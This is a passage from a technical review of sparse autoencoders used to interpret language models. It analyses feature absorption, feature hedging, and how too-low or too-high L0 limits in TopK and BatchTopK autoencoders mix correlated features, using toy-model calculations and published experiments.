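The proof has a small gap because it lets the child's decoder column have length √(1 + δ²), which is more than 1 and so understates the sparsity penalty. If the column is held at length 1, the total activation on joint inputs is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. The conclusion therefore holds, but the saving in the example is 0.03λ, not the 0.05λ given by the paper's formula.

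The proof also compares only the members of one family. A theorem from Lionel Levine covers all dictionaries with two columns. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invited mathematicians to work on open problems from a repository called MAIS, and one of its research agendas treats two nested features. According to Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, the theorem shows that the best dictionary has one column on the parent and one on the joint direction, scaled to length 1. The theorem assumes exact coding, meaning there is no encoder and every input gets the activations that minimise its loss.

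When the strengths are fixed, the absorbed dictionary in effect gives each distinct input its own latent, because f₁ and f₁ + f₂ each lie exactly along one of its columns. The total activation on every input therefore equals its lower limit, the length of the reconstruction, so no dictionary of any width can have a lower loss. An ordinary encoder can reach this loss too, since the absorbed weights with a bias of −λ/2 on each latent produce exactly the best activations.

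For more than two features, Levine poses an open question: when does every lowest-loss dictionary recover the true directions, and when does it merge those that occur together, depending on how much the directions overlap and how their firing correlates? *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a partial answer. It finds that dictionary learning tends to keep features whose range stays the same when another feature switches off. A nested pair fails this condition because switching off the parent also switches off the child. Trained autoencoders do not necessarily reach the lowest-loss dictionary. Plascencia trained them on 256 planted features, many of them nested, and found no latent that met the criterion for a merged pair.

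### Training on a nested pair

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin's group changed their control run with four independent features so that feature 1 fired only when feature 0 did. As in the example above, feature 1 still fired 5% of the time overall and feature 0 fired 25% of the time. The autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for this pair and still recovered the other two features perfectly.

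The L1 coefficient in this run was 0.00003, so absorption lowered the loss by less than a millionth, whereas failing to reconstruct one feature raises it by 1. Training still produced absorption within 100 million activations, which was possible because nothing in the loss opposed it.

Chanin's group then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. The table shows the activations they published in 2024 for inputs from these runs.

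| Variant | Parent's latent, both firing | Child's latent, both firing | Child's latent, child alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict nesting, all strengths 1 | 0 | 1.42 | – |
| Parent's strength varies; here 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | – |
| Parent's strength varies; here 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 | – |
| Parent's strength varies; here 0.75 | 0 | 1.26 | – |
| Child sometimes alone, λ = 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
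| Child sometimes alone, λ = 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

In the second variant, the parent's strength varies around 1 with a spread of 0.1. A single joint latent adds parent and child in a fixed proportion, so it can't reproduce this variation, and the parent's latent has to correct for it. The numbers fit a simple rule: the child's column carries about 0.78 units of parent for every unit of child, and the parent's latent supplies the remainder, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent already adds slightly too much parent, and the parent's latent can't subtract, so it stays off. Chanin's group call this partial absorption. It may confuse people reading the latents more than full absorption does, because the parent's latent fires on some joint inputs but at about a fifth of its usual strength.

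In the third variant, the child fires with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. At λ = 0.005, the parent's latent still fired on joint inputs, but with an activation of 0.61 instead of 1. At λ = 0.02, it did not fire at all. The child's latent then had an activation of 0.70 when the child was alone, so the reconstruction contained half the child and half the parent, even though the parent was absent.

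A higher penalty gave more absorption, as the theory predicts, but the loss alone does not explain how much there was. If 5% of the child's firings happen without the parent, the standard loss at λ = 0.02 is lowest when the child's column turns about 10 degrees towards the parent, but in the trained autoencoder it had turned 45. At λ = 0.005 the best angle is about 3 degrees, but the published activations imply about 21. Either training settled on a worse solution than the best one, or the runs scaled the loss or drew the features differently from what this calculation assumes.

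### Counting latents instead of adding up activations

Absorption can also help autoencoders without an L1 penalty, because it lowers the number of latents that fire. In the example above, the planted solution uses 0.30 latents per input on average and the absorbed one uses 0.25. Chanin's group tested this with a BatchTopK autoencoder limited to an average of two latents per input. The data had 12 perpendicular features. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of inputs. The autoencoder again absorbed the parent.

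That limit was too low for the correct dictionary to reconstruct everything, because an average of 2.14 planted features fire on each input. Absorption removes one firing from the 24% of inputs that contain the child feature, which lowers the average to 1.90. The run therefore shows that BatchTopK autoencoders absorb when the limit is slightly too low, but not what they do when it is high enough for the planted solution.

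Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that absorption should go away if the maximum number of active latents is fixed at the number the true features need and training minimises squared error alone, so that firing fewer latents doesn't reduce the loss. Under these conditions, they prove that near-optimal dictionaries recover the most common features first and, once they are wide enough, both parents and children. One reason to expect this is that the absorbed dictionary can't represent an input whose child is stronger than its parent, because the parent's latent would need a negative activation. In sparse autoencoders trained on two text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that recovery at every level of three hierarchies was highest at one of the two largest widths, 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases, parents became harder to find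 as width increased before recovery improved. The result depends on choosing the limit well, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

*HiPACE*, from September 2026, puts a price on every active latent and asks when a whole family of children collapses into one direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, generate activations as follows:

1. Take a parent direction v and K residual directions r₁, …, r_K, all perpendicular and of length 1.
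2. Define each child as uᵢ = v + αrᵢ, where α sets how much the children differ from each other.
3. Switch each child on independently with probability p, and add up the active ones.

If k children are active, the input is kv plus α times the sum of their residuals. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each latent that fires, however strongly. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs the input exactly at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the parent direction fires one latent at strength k and misses all the residuals, so it costs λ + α²k. The parent direction alone is cheaper when

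λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 for two active children and 0.31 for five, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. More active children favor the shared latent, because it reduces the loss by λ for every child after the first and increases it by α² for each child.

For 30 combinations of K and α², Zhang and colleagues drew 20,000 inputs and found the λ at which the parent direction gave a lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two active children. The formula's prediction was always within 5.3% of this value. This is a weak test, because the check adds up the same loss terms as the derivation and only replaces the varying number of active children with its most common value. Trained TopK autoencoders are better evidence. The crossover was within one step of the predicted latent limit in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had 16 children, and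 those dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the residuals.

Parent absorption, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, is almost the reverse of the absorption Chanin's group describe. In *HiPACE* the children are absorbed into a parent latent, whereas in the "short" example the parent is absorbed into the child. *HiPACE*'s alternative, one latent per child, has the parent's direction in every decoder column and no parent latent, so it is already fully absorbed in the sense Chanin's group use. A dictionary with a separate latent for v and for each rᵢ would incur a penalty of λ(k + 1), which is always higher than the penalty with one latent per child, so the parent and its children don't get separate latents on either side of the threshold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold does not predict gaps in a latent's firing.

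The formula also requires at least two children to be active at once. With one active child, using the child's latent gives a loss of λ and using the parent direction gives λ + α², so the collapse never lowers the loss. Siblings such as "apple" and "banana" rarely describe the same word, so the threshold may not matter often in language. Zhang and colleagues ran a preregistered test on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using the size of each word family in place of the number of active children. They found a correlation of +0.41, where the theory required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a measure that compares how well decoder columns match a family's shared direction and its individual children. On word families they had not used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, both in the predicted direction. These results are encouraging, but they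 devised the measure after the first one failed and tested it on only one model.

### A latent with gaps

*A is for Absorption* describes an example from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent in a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. It fires on many S-words but not on "short", although the model can spell that word.

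A second latent fires on "short" instead. Its decoder column has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching this latent off made the model much worse at naming the first letter. The effect nearly vanished when Chanin's group removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent before switching it off. In another example, from *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a latent for female words stops firing on "Lily".

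People usually work out what a latent means by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. This doesn't reveal absorption, because all of those texts do contain the parent feature. The failures are in texts where the parent is present but the latent doesn't fire, and finding them requires another way to tell that the parent is present. This is easy when the parent is a word's first letter, but a concept such as deception may have no independent label.

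The gap can also be much larger than in the toy runs. With one child on 5% of inputs and a parent on 25%, the parent's latent misses a fifth of its cases. Each further child that gets its own latent can remove another share, and if every input with the parent also contains some such child, the parent's latent has nothing left to fire on. A wider autoencoder has room for more children, and Chanin's group found more absorption in the wider and sparser autoencoders they tested. Absorption also makes edits less precise. Switching off the "short" latent to remove the word also removes part of the information the model uses to identify its first letter, while switching off the "starts with S" latent leaves that information in place for "short".

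## What does a dictionary with too few latents do with correlated features?

When a dictionary has too few latents, one of two correlated features may have a latent while the other has none. The latent then takes in part of the other feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but using a narrow dictionary to reduce it can cause hedging.

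In practice, autoencoders probably often have too few latents and train on correlated features. Even very wide autoencoders trained on language models appear to miss some of the model's features, and few features are completely independent of all others. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training only 4,096 latents on the 16,384 planted features, because they expect any autoencoder for a language model to be too narrow.

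### One latent for two features

The simplest test has two planted features and an autoencoder with a single latent. Chanin and colleagues drew two perpendicular unit vectors, f₁ and f₂, in 50 dimensions and let each feature fire at strength 1, so every input was 0, f₁, f₂ or f₁ + f₂. As in the four relationships tabulated earlier, f₁ fired on 25% of inputs, and f₂ fired with probability q₁ when f₁ was present and q₀ when it was absent. Ideally, the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

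Ordinary regression predicts what the latent will learn instead. Suppose that it fires at strength 1 whenever f₁ is present and is silent otherwise. The reconstruction then has only two possible values. It equals the bias b when the latent is silent and b + d when the latent fires, where d is what the latent adds. Squared error is lowest when each value is the average of the inputs that it has to represent:

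b = average input without f₁ = q₀f₂

b + d = average input with f₁ = f₁ + q₁f₂

Subtracting one from the other gives

d = f₁ + (q₁ − q₀)f₂

The latent's decoder therefore has a component along f₂ unless q₁ and q₀ are equal, which happens only if the two features are independent. The decoder column has length 1, so the latent's activation makes up the difference in length. The table compares this prediction with what the trained autoencoders learned.

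| Setting | q₁ | q₀ | Predicted f₂ in the latent | Predicted f₂ in the bias | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Latent is f₁ alone; bias is 0.2f₂ |
| Nested, f₂ the child | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | About a quarter as much f₂ as f₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | Some f₂ at λ = 0.001, none at λ = 0.1 |
| Anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | A negative amount of f₂ |

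The independent case matches exactly, including the size of the bias. Chanin and colleagues describe the bias as a latent that is always on. No feature can fire without it, so every feature is nested under it, and it includes a share of each feature that has no latent. For f₂ that share is 0.2, so the error from f₂ is 0.8 on the fifth of inputs that contain it and 0.2 on the rest. This lowers the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16.

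The vector d is also the difference between the average input with f₁ and the average input without it. Researchers often compute this difference from labelled examples to find the direction of a concept. Even perfect labels for f₁ would give the same mixture, because f₂ occurs at a different rate when f₁ is present. Hedging therefore isn't a failure to detect f₁.

### Why a quarter and not a fifth

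In the nested setting, the regression predicts 0.2 units of f₂ for each unit of f₁, but Chanin and colleagues found about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. The prediction is lower because the regression assumes that the latent fires at the same strength on every input that contains f₁. Once the decoder contains some f₂, inputs with both features are best reconstructed with a higher activation than inputs with f₁ alone, so the encoder also turns towards f₂. This gives the inputs with both features more influence on the decoder, which then takes in a little more f₂. The process continues until the latent points along the direction of greatest variance in the data, which for these firing rates contains 0.25 units of f₂ for each unit of f₁.

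Rotating the encoder reduces the squared error much less than changing the decoder does. A latent for f₁ alone, with no bias, leaves a squared error of 1 on the 5% of inputs that also contain f₂, or 0.050 on average. Adding 0.2 units of f₂ to the decoder lowers the average to 0.040, and rotating the encoder as well lowers it to 0.038.

The mixture would barely lower a recovery score, since f₁ plus a quarter of f₂ still has a cosine of 0.97 with f₁. It matters more when someone uses the latent to edit a model, because adding the latent's direction also adds some of the child feature, f₂. If f₁ were "dog" and f₂ "golden retriever", an edit meant to add only "dog" would also add a little "golden retriever".

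### Where the loss has its minimum

Chanin and colleagues then computed the loss without any training, to check that the optimiser had not caused the mixture. They used a tied autoencoder, in which the encoder and decoder share one direction that describes the whole latent. They moved this direction in steps from f₁ to f₂, keeping its length at 1, and calculated the expected loss at each step. The features were nested, with f₂ as the child, and there were two sets of firing rates. The losses below follow from those rates, with no L1 penalty and no bias.

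| Inputs | Latent along f₁ | Latent along f₁ + f₂ | Lowest loss | Angle of the best latent from f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% parent alone, 10% both | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 17° |
| 10% parent alone, 30% both | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 40° |

Each curve has a single minimum, which lies between f₁ and the even blend at 45 degrees. When the child is usually present, the best latent is close to the even blend. Training will therefore move a latent away from f₁ even if it starts exactly there, so a better starting point or a different learning rate would not help it learn f₁.

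An L1 coefficient of 0.1 moves the minimum by less than a fifth of a degree, towards the child. In the first row, turning the latent from f₁ to the best angle raises the penalty by about 0.001 and lowers the squared error by 0.030.

Squared error favours mixtures because it grows faster than the error itself. If the dictionary misses f₂, the squared error is 1 on each input where f₂ is present. Including a fifth of f₂ every time the latent fires reduces that to 0.64 and adds only 0.04 on each input where f₂ is absent. A small enough amount of a missing feature always removes more error than it adds, as long as the feature is more common when the latent fires than when it doesn't. The name hedging fits because mixing reduces a large error on a few inputs by adding a small error on many.

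### When a stronger penalty helps

When features are positively correlated but not nested, f₂ sometimes fires alone, on 7.5% of inputs in this experiment. A latent whose direction has shifted towards f₂ also fires weakly on those inputs, and the L1 penalty adds to the loss each time it does. Chanin and colleagues saw clear mixing at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and none at 0.1. They conclude that a strong enough penalty can prevent hedging if the correlation is weak enough.

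The loss only partly explains this result. With no penalty, the lowest-loss latent has about 0.23 units of f₂ for each unit of f₁, more than the regression's 0.1, because it also fires on inputs with f₂ alone. A penalty of 0.1 should lower this to about 0.18. A penalty of 0.3 stops the latent from firing on f₂ alone, but the decoder should still keep about 0.13. The penalty then depends on the latent's activations and no longer on how much f₂ the decoder adds, so it doesn't reduce the mixture further. The clean latent at a penalty of 0.1 therefore suggests that either training stopped short of the lowest loss or the experiment scaled the two loss terms differently. A stronger penalty does reduce the mixture, but the toy run probably overstates by how much.

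The sparsity penalty does not prevent a latent from mixing nested features. The child feature never fires without its parent, so a parent latent that contains some of the child does not fire on any additional inputs. Raising the penalty did not remove the mixture.

For anticorrelated features, the penalty does not discourage mixing and may encourage it. The encoder gains a negative amount of f₂, which lowers the latent's activation when both features are present. Reconstruction error and the penalty are then both lower with the mixture, and Chanin and colleagues found that increasing the penalty did nothing to remove it. The negative part of the decoder corrects for the bias, which adds 0.2f₂ to every reconstruction although f₂ is present on only 10% of the inputs with f₁. It has no sensible interpretation as a concept.

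### Adding the second latent

To test whether the shortage of latents caused the mixing, Chanin and colleagues trained one autoencoder with two latents on the same positively correlated data and another on the same anticorrelated data. In the positive case they kept the penalty coefficient at 0.001, which had produced hedging with one latent. Both autoencoders recovered both features perfectly. The data were unchanged, as was the penalty in the positive case, so the correlation alone cannot have caused the mixing.

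This is expected from the loss when the penalty is small. With a latent for each feature, the reconstruction is already exact, so the latents don't have to make up for a missing feature. The L1 penalty is still lower when the two latents turn slightly towards each other, as it was for Till's common pair, but at a penalty of 0.001 the best turn for the positively correlated features is about a hundredth of a degree.

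The control leaves out the nested pair, because adding a second latent does not fix that case. In *A is for Absorption*, an autoencoder with one latent per feature learned the absorbed solution on a pair with the same firing rates as the nested features in the one-latent run.

### More than one missing feature

A real dictionary has thousands of latents and lacks an unknown number of features. The regression extends to this case if the dictionary's latents fire correctly. Each missing feature is then regressed on all the latents, and each latent's decoder adds the missing feature's direction in proportion to that latent's coefficient. Suppose a missing feature tends to occur with f₁ only because both tend to occur with f₃. If f₃ has a latent, the missing feature goes mostly into f₃'s latent, and f₁'s latent stays clean. How badly a latent is contaminated therefore depends on which other features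 have latents, as well as on its own correlations.

Many weak correlations can together pull a latent far from its feature. Suppose a latent tracks f₁, and the dictionary is missing 1,000 other features whose directions are perpendicular to f₁ and to one another. If each is 5 percentage points more or less common when f₁ is present, each adds a component of size only 0.05 to the latent's decoder direction. Together these components have a length of about 1.6, which is more than the length of f₁, and the cosine between the latent and f₁ would be 0.53. Nobody knows whether language models have correlations of this size and number. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to look like noise in every latent, and they suspect it is one reason sparse autoencoders do worse than simple supervised classifiers. Their toy runs are consistent with this but can't confirm it.

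It also matters a great deal which of two nested features has the latent. Consider a parent that fires on 10% of inputs and a child that fires on 1%:

- If only the parent has a latent, the child is present on 10% of the inputs where the latent fires and on none of the others. The decoder takes in 0.10 of the child.
- If only the child has a latent, the parent is present on every input where the latent fires and on 9% of the others. The decoder takes in 0.91 of the parent.

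The correlation between the two features is the same either way. Training gives latents first to the features that account for the most squared error, which are common or strong, so the parent will often have the latent. A rare feature can still come first if it is strong enough, but in this example the child would need to be a little more than three times as strong as its parent.

### Hedging and absorption compared

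A child's latent that carries 0.91 of its parent looks very much like the result of absorption, but under absorption the parent also has its own latent. The table compares the two faults when the parent has a latent, using the firing rates of 25% and 5%.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have a latent? | No | Yes |
| Cost that the fault lowers | Squared error | Sparsity cost |
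| Parent's encoder | f₁ + 0.25f₂ | f₁ − f₂ |
| Parent's decoder | f₁ + 0.25f₂ | f₁ |
| Parent's latent when the child is present | Fires about 25% more strongly | Does not fire |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Relationship it needs | Any correlation | Nested, or nearly so |

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues use these opposite effects to balance hedging against absorption in a variant of the Matryoshka autoencoder. The decoder is the better place to look for hedging, because absorption leaves the parent's decoder column unchanged. Their measure of hedging in language models therefore tracks how decoder columns change when an autoencoder gains new latents.

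In later work, Zhang and colleagues use "hedging" to mean a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. They rule it out as an explanation for their Pythia-160m results because the median cosine between the two directions was 0.94. This does not rule out hedging in the original sense, which turns the encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, so the two directions can agree almost perfectly even when hedging is heavy. A large mismatch is more a sign of absorption.

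The causes in the table also overlap somewhat. Reconstruction can be incomplete because the dictionary has too few latents or because too few are allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong* that correlated features mix for the same reason when the limit on firing latents is too low, even if every feature has a latent. Hedging requires an error that the correct latents cannot remove and a correlation that can be used to reduce it.

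Changing the width therefore reduces one fault and worsens the other. In a discussion below the post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a co-author said that wider autoencoders should learn cleaner features but make absorption "a lot worse". A dictionary of any practical width trained on a language model probably has both faults.

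## Can a wide enough dictionary still mix features if too few or too many latents fire?

A dictionary with a latent for every planted feature can still mix correlated features if the autoencoder lets too few latents fire. On some inputs, an active feature's latent then can't fire, which leaves the same kind of error as a feature with no latent at all. Letting too many latents fire also causes mixing, because many dictionaries besides the planted one can then reconstruct the data perfectly. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested both cases against the true L0, the average number of planted features active on an input.

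### A limit instead of a price

An L1 penalty adds to the loss in proportion to the size of each activation. A TopK autoencoder instead lets at most k latents fire and trains on squared error alone, so firing another latent within that limit adds no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted this design partly because the L1 penalty shrinks every activation, and partly because TopK let them choose L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it.

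The limit also makes latents compete. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a TopK latent can switch off because other latents outrank it, even though the evidence for its feature has not changed. Gao and colleagues had already suspected that using exactly k latents on every input was a mistake, and wanted to limit the average instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. After training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces this rule, so the result for one input no longer depends on the others in its batch. On language model activations, the BatchTopK autoencoder used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

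Limiting how many latents can fire is equivalent to adding a sparsity penalty whose strength adjusts until the autoencoder meets the limit. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK in effect sets a separate penalty strength for each input, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. If the limit is higher than the data need, the penalty falls to zero and the loss no longer favours a sparse solution.

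### Five features and slightly too few firings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions and trained BatchTopK autoencoders with five latents on 15 million inputs. Each feature fired on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five features. At 1.8, the latents for f₁ to f₄ each mixed in a positive amount of f₀ but none of one another's features. The second autoencoder started from the planted solution and training moved it away, so a bad starting point cannot explain the mixing.

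With a correlation of −0.4, the four latents took in a negative amount of f₀ instead. At zero correlation there was no mixing. The tested correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, the strongest that one feature can have with each of four mutually uncorrelated ones, and mixing grew as the correlation moved away from zero in either direction. Mixing also grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents were so deformed that they no longer resembled the features. Letting the planted directions overlap made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern.

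Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry most about anticorrelated features, because most concepts in language are unrelated. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which is not a meaningful concept. Features this rare are only weakly anticorrelated, so each component would be tiny, but a latent could collect thousands of them.

### Why mixing lowers the error

This example uses the pair in which each feature fires on 10% of inputs and both fire together on 5%. The autoencoder has one latent for each feature and no biases, and only one latent can fire on each input.

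1. When both features are present, only one latent can fire, say the one for f₁. The planted dictionary then leaves out f₂ completely, for a squared error of 1.
2. If the latent for f₁ turns slightly towards f₂, it recovers some of f₂ on the joint inputs. In exchange, it adds a little f₂ when f₁ is alone.
3. As under an L1 penalty, a small enough turn always lowers the error.
4. The error is lowest at a turn of about 32 degrees, where the latent contains 0.62 units of f₂ for each unit of f₁.

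| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, planted | Squared error, latent turned 32° |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 5% | 0 | 0.28 |
| f₂ alone | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.019 |

With an L1 penalty of 0.1 and no limit, the best turn for the same pair was only about 3 degrees and lowered the loss by 1%, compared with 62% here. The turned latent still has a cosine of 0.85 with f₁, which is above the 0.8 threshold for recovery.

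Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK autoencoders that have no biases and use the same directions for encoder and decoder. If any input has more than k active features, the planted dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error. The proof requires only that the features sometimes fire together, not that they correlate. In the example above, two independent features that each fire on 10% of inputs would still turn a latent by about 6 degrees.

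This seems to contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiment, which found no mixing at zero correlation. It probably found none because it used BatchTopK and biases. A BatchTopK latent fires when its activation passes a threshold that is nearly the same for every input, so if the features are independent, one latent firing carries no information about which other features are missing. The bias covers the average of what is missing, and mixing features into the latents would not improve the reconstruction further. Under TopK, a feature goes missing because other latents fired, so those latents do carry information about it, and mixing improves the reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train TopK autoencoders and expected them to behave like BatchTopK ones, but by this reasoning they should mix features more.

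Biases also explain the negative mixtures, as they do in hedging. The proof's formula depends on the product of two positive strengths, so it can predict only positive mixing, although a remark after the proof suggests otherwise.

In the five-feature model, the autoencoder must drop one firing in ten. Dropping firings of f₀ hurts reconstruction least, because the other four latents all help to predict f₀. Once they represent part of f₀, its own latent needs to fire less often, leaving more firings for other features.

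### Fifty features

The larger model had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions with a random correlation matrix. Firing rates fell evenly from 34.5% for the first feature to 5% for the last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although the rates they list add up to 9.9. They again trained the autoencoders on 15 million inputs, with 50 latents and an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

With 11 latents firing per input, the autoencoder recovered every feature. With 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. A common feature uses more of the allowed firings, so spreading it over other latents probably frees more of them. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

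*l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post, reports a similar experiment with 20 features, of which 19 were more likely to fire when the first one did. The true L0 was about 5. At an L0 of 4, the first feature had leaked into all the other latents, and at 3 the latents for the ten or so most common features were unrecognisable. At 6 a few latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly broken. An L0 of 8 is too high by about the same proportion as 18 is when the true value is 11, yet the damage was much greater, so the proportional excess alone doesn't predict how many latents stay correct.

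### Too many solutions

The errors above the true L0 are not hedging. The planted dictionary reconstructs everything exactly, so there is no missing feature to compensate for. But other dictionaries do equally well. For two features with strengths a₁ and a₂, suppose that the first latent adds f₁ − ½f₂ and the second adds f₂ (ignoring the lengths of the columns). The activations

latent 1 = a₁

latent 2 = a₂ + ½a₁

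reproduce every input exactly, and an ordinary encoder can compute them. The only difference is that two latents now fire when f₁ is alone. For the pair that fires together on 5% of inputs, this raises L0 from 0.20 to 0.25. A BatchTopK limit of 0.25 therefore treats the two dictionaries as equal. At a limit of 0.20, the second dictionary has to drop some firings, and the planted one has the lower error.

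Any other fraction would work in place of the half, and more such dictionaries fit as the allowed L0 rises further above the true L0. If every latent could fire on every input, any set of directions that spans the same space would fit, because the biases could keep all the activations positive.

So an L0 that is too low lets another dictionary outperform the planted one, while an L0 that is too high only lets others match it. The two errors also differ in how easily training can undo them. The forum post describes a run in which k fell slowly from 10 to 2. The latents were wrong at first, matched the features perfectly at 5, and were wrong again below that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that an L0 that drops too low, even temporarily, can leave an autoencoder permanently stuck in a poor solution. They recommend starting with L0 too high and lowering it.

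### Ranking autoencoders by reconstruction

Researchers usually train each design at several values of L0, plot how much of the variance in the activations it reconstructs, and judge the design with the higher curve to be better. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda argue for BatchTopK largely from such comparisons, and they did not directly test whether people could interpret the latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the planted dictionary on such a plot, keeping its encoder and decoder fixed and varying only the number of latents that could fire. Below the true L0, the planted dictionary reconstructed worse than the trained autoencoders, so a training method that found exactly the right features would score worse there than one that didn't. At an L0 of 5 in the 50-feature model, the planted dictionary's mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained autoencoder. At an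 L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the planted dictionary, though their latents hardly resembled any feature. In the forum post's model, the correct dictionary limited to four latents had an error of 0.53, and the mixed one had an error of 0.42.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the planted dictionary, which has no bias, because the trained one can use its bias to add the average of whatever is missing. Based on a rough estimate from the firing rates, the bias accounts for about a third of the gap between 4.88 and 2.73, and the rest comes from the advantage of mixing features.

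The plot also fails above the true L0, where correct and degenerate dictionaries can both reconstruct perfectly. A large error that remains even when plenty of latents can fire still indicates that the dictionary is missing something. Gao and colleagues noted a more extreme problem in a footnote. With unlimited latents and k = 1, an autoencoder can reconstruct everything by covering the space with directions, without learning anything. They therefore also tested how well single latents predicted 61 known properties of text, such as sentiment. On GPT-2 small, these scores rose and then fell as k increased. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result is more worrying than that problem because it requires neither an enormous dictionary nor an unusual L0.

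### Is there one correct L0?

A correct L0 rarely exists for TopK, although the forum post argues that researchers should assume one does and try to find it. If the five features in the small model were independent, 34% of inputs would contain fewer than two of them and 32% would contain more than two. A k of 2 matches the average but fits only about a third of inputs. The planted dictionary would be exact on every input only at k = 5, which imposes no sparsity because every latent can fire.

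*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows the same problem with five planted concepts, each filling its own subspace of between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders used about the same number of latents for every concept, and reconstructed a concept well only if k was larger than its number of dimensions. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns a separate k for each input, and finds that k rises with the complexity of the text or image.

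BatchTopK needs only the average L0 to be right, which explains why it recovered the features at an L0 of 2 and of 11 although the number of active features varied. But it applies one threshold to all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see no reason why every latent should have the same best threshold, and suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders avoid this problem because they learn a threshold for each latent, with a penalty for firing. In the 50-feature model, they stayed close to the true L0 of 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths.

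The correct L0 also depends on the width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the cleanest dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, the combined firing rate of the 25 most common features. Even those dictionaries mixed features, because the other 25 features had no latent. The best L0 can also depend on how the latents will be used. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45 on *SynthSAEBench*, whose true L0 is 34, latents at a higher L0 missed fewer of their features' firings but fired more often when the feature was absent.

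In a comment on the forum post, a reader asked what the goal should be if a model has almost infinitely many features, each rarer or less important than the last, then withdrew the question because it was about width. A co-author replied that L0 is a separate matter, because only a small number of features should be active on any one input, however many exist. That holds only if firing rates fall quickly enough with rank. If a feature's firing rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, quadrupling the number of features doubles the number active on each input, and the true L0 has no upper limit. There might still be a useful L0 for a given width, but it would depend on the dictionary as much as on the model.

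The co-author also said that setting L0 correctly involves no trade-off with absorption and should always help. The toy models can't settle this, because the post varied feature strengths specifically to prevent absorption, and neither it nor *Sparse but Wrong* planted nested features. When strengths are fixed, the absorbed dictionary needs fewer firings than the planted one, so using the true L0 does not rule out absorption.

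The post also describes an attempt to avoid needing to know the true L0, which was 5. One autoencoder was trained on the sum of two squared errors, one with 4 latents firing and one with 8. With equal weights, the first feature got its own latent but still leaked into other latents. When the error with 8 latents had 20 times the weight of the other, the autoencoder recovered all 20 features. This is promising, but the experimenters knew the answer when they chose the two limits and the weight.

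## Which correlated features can an ideal dictionary keep apart?

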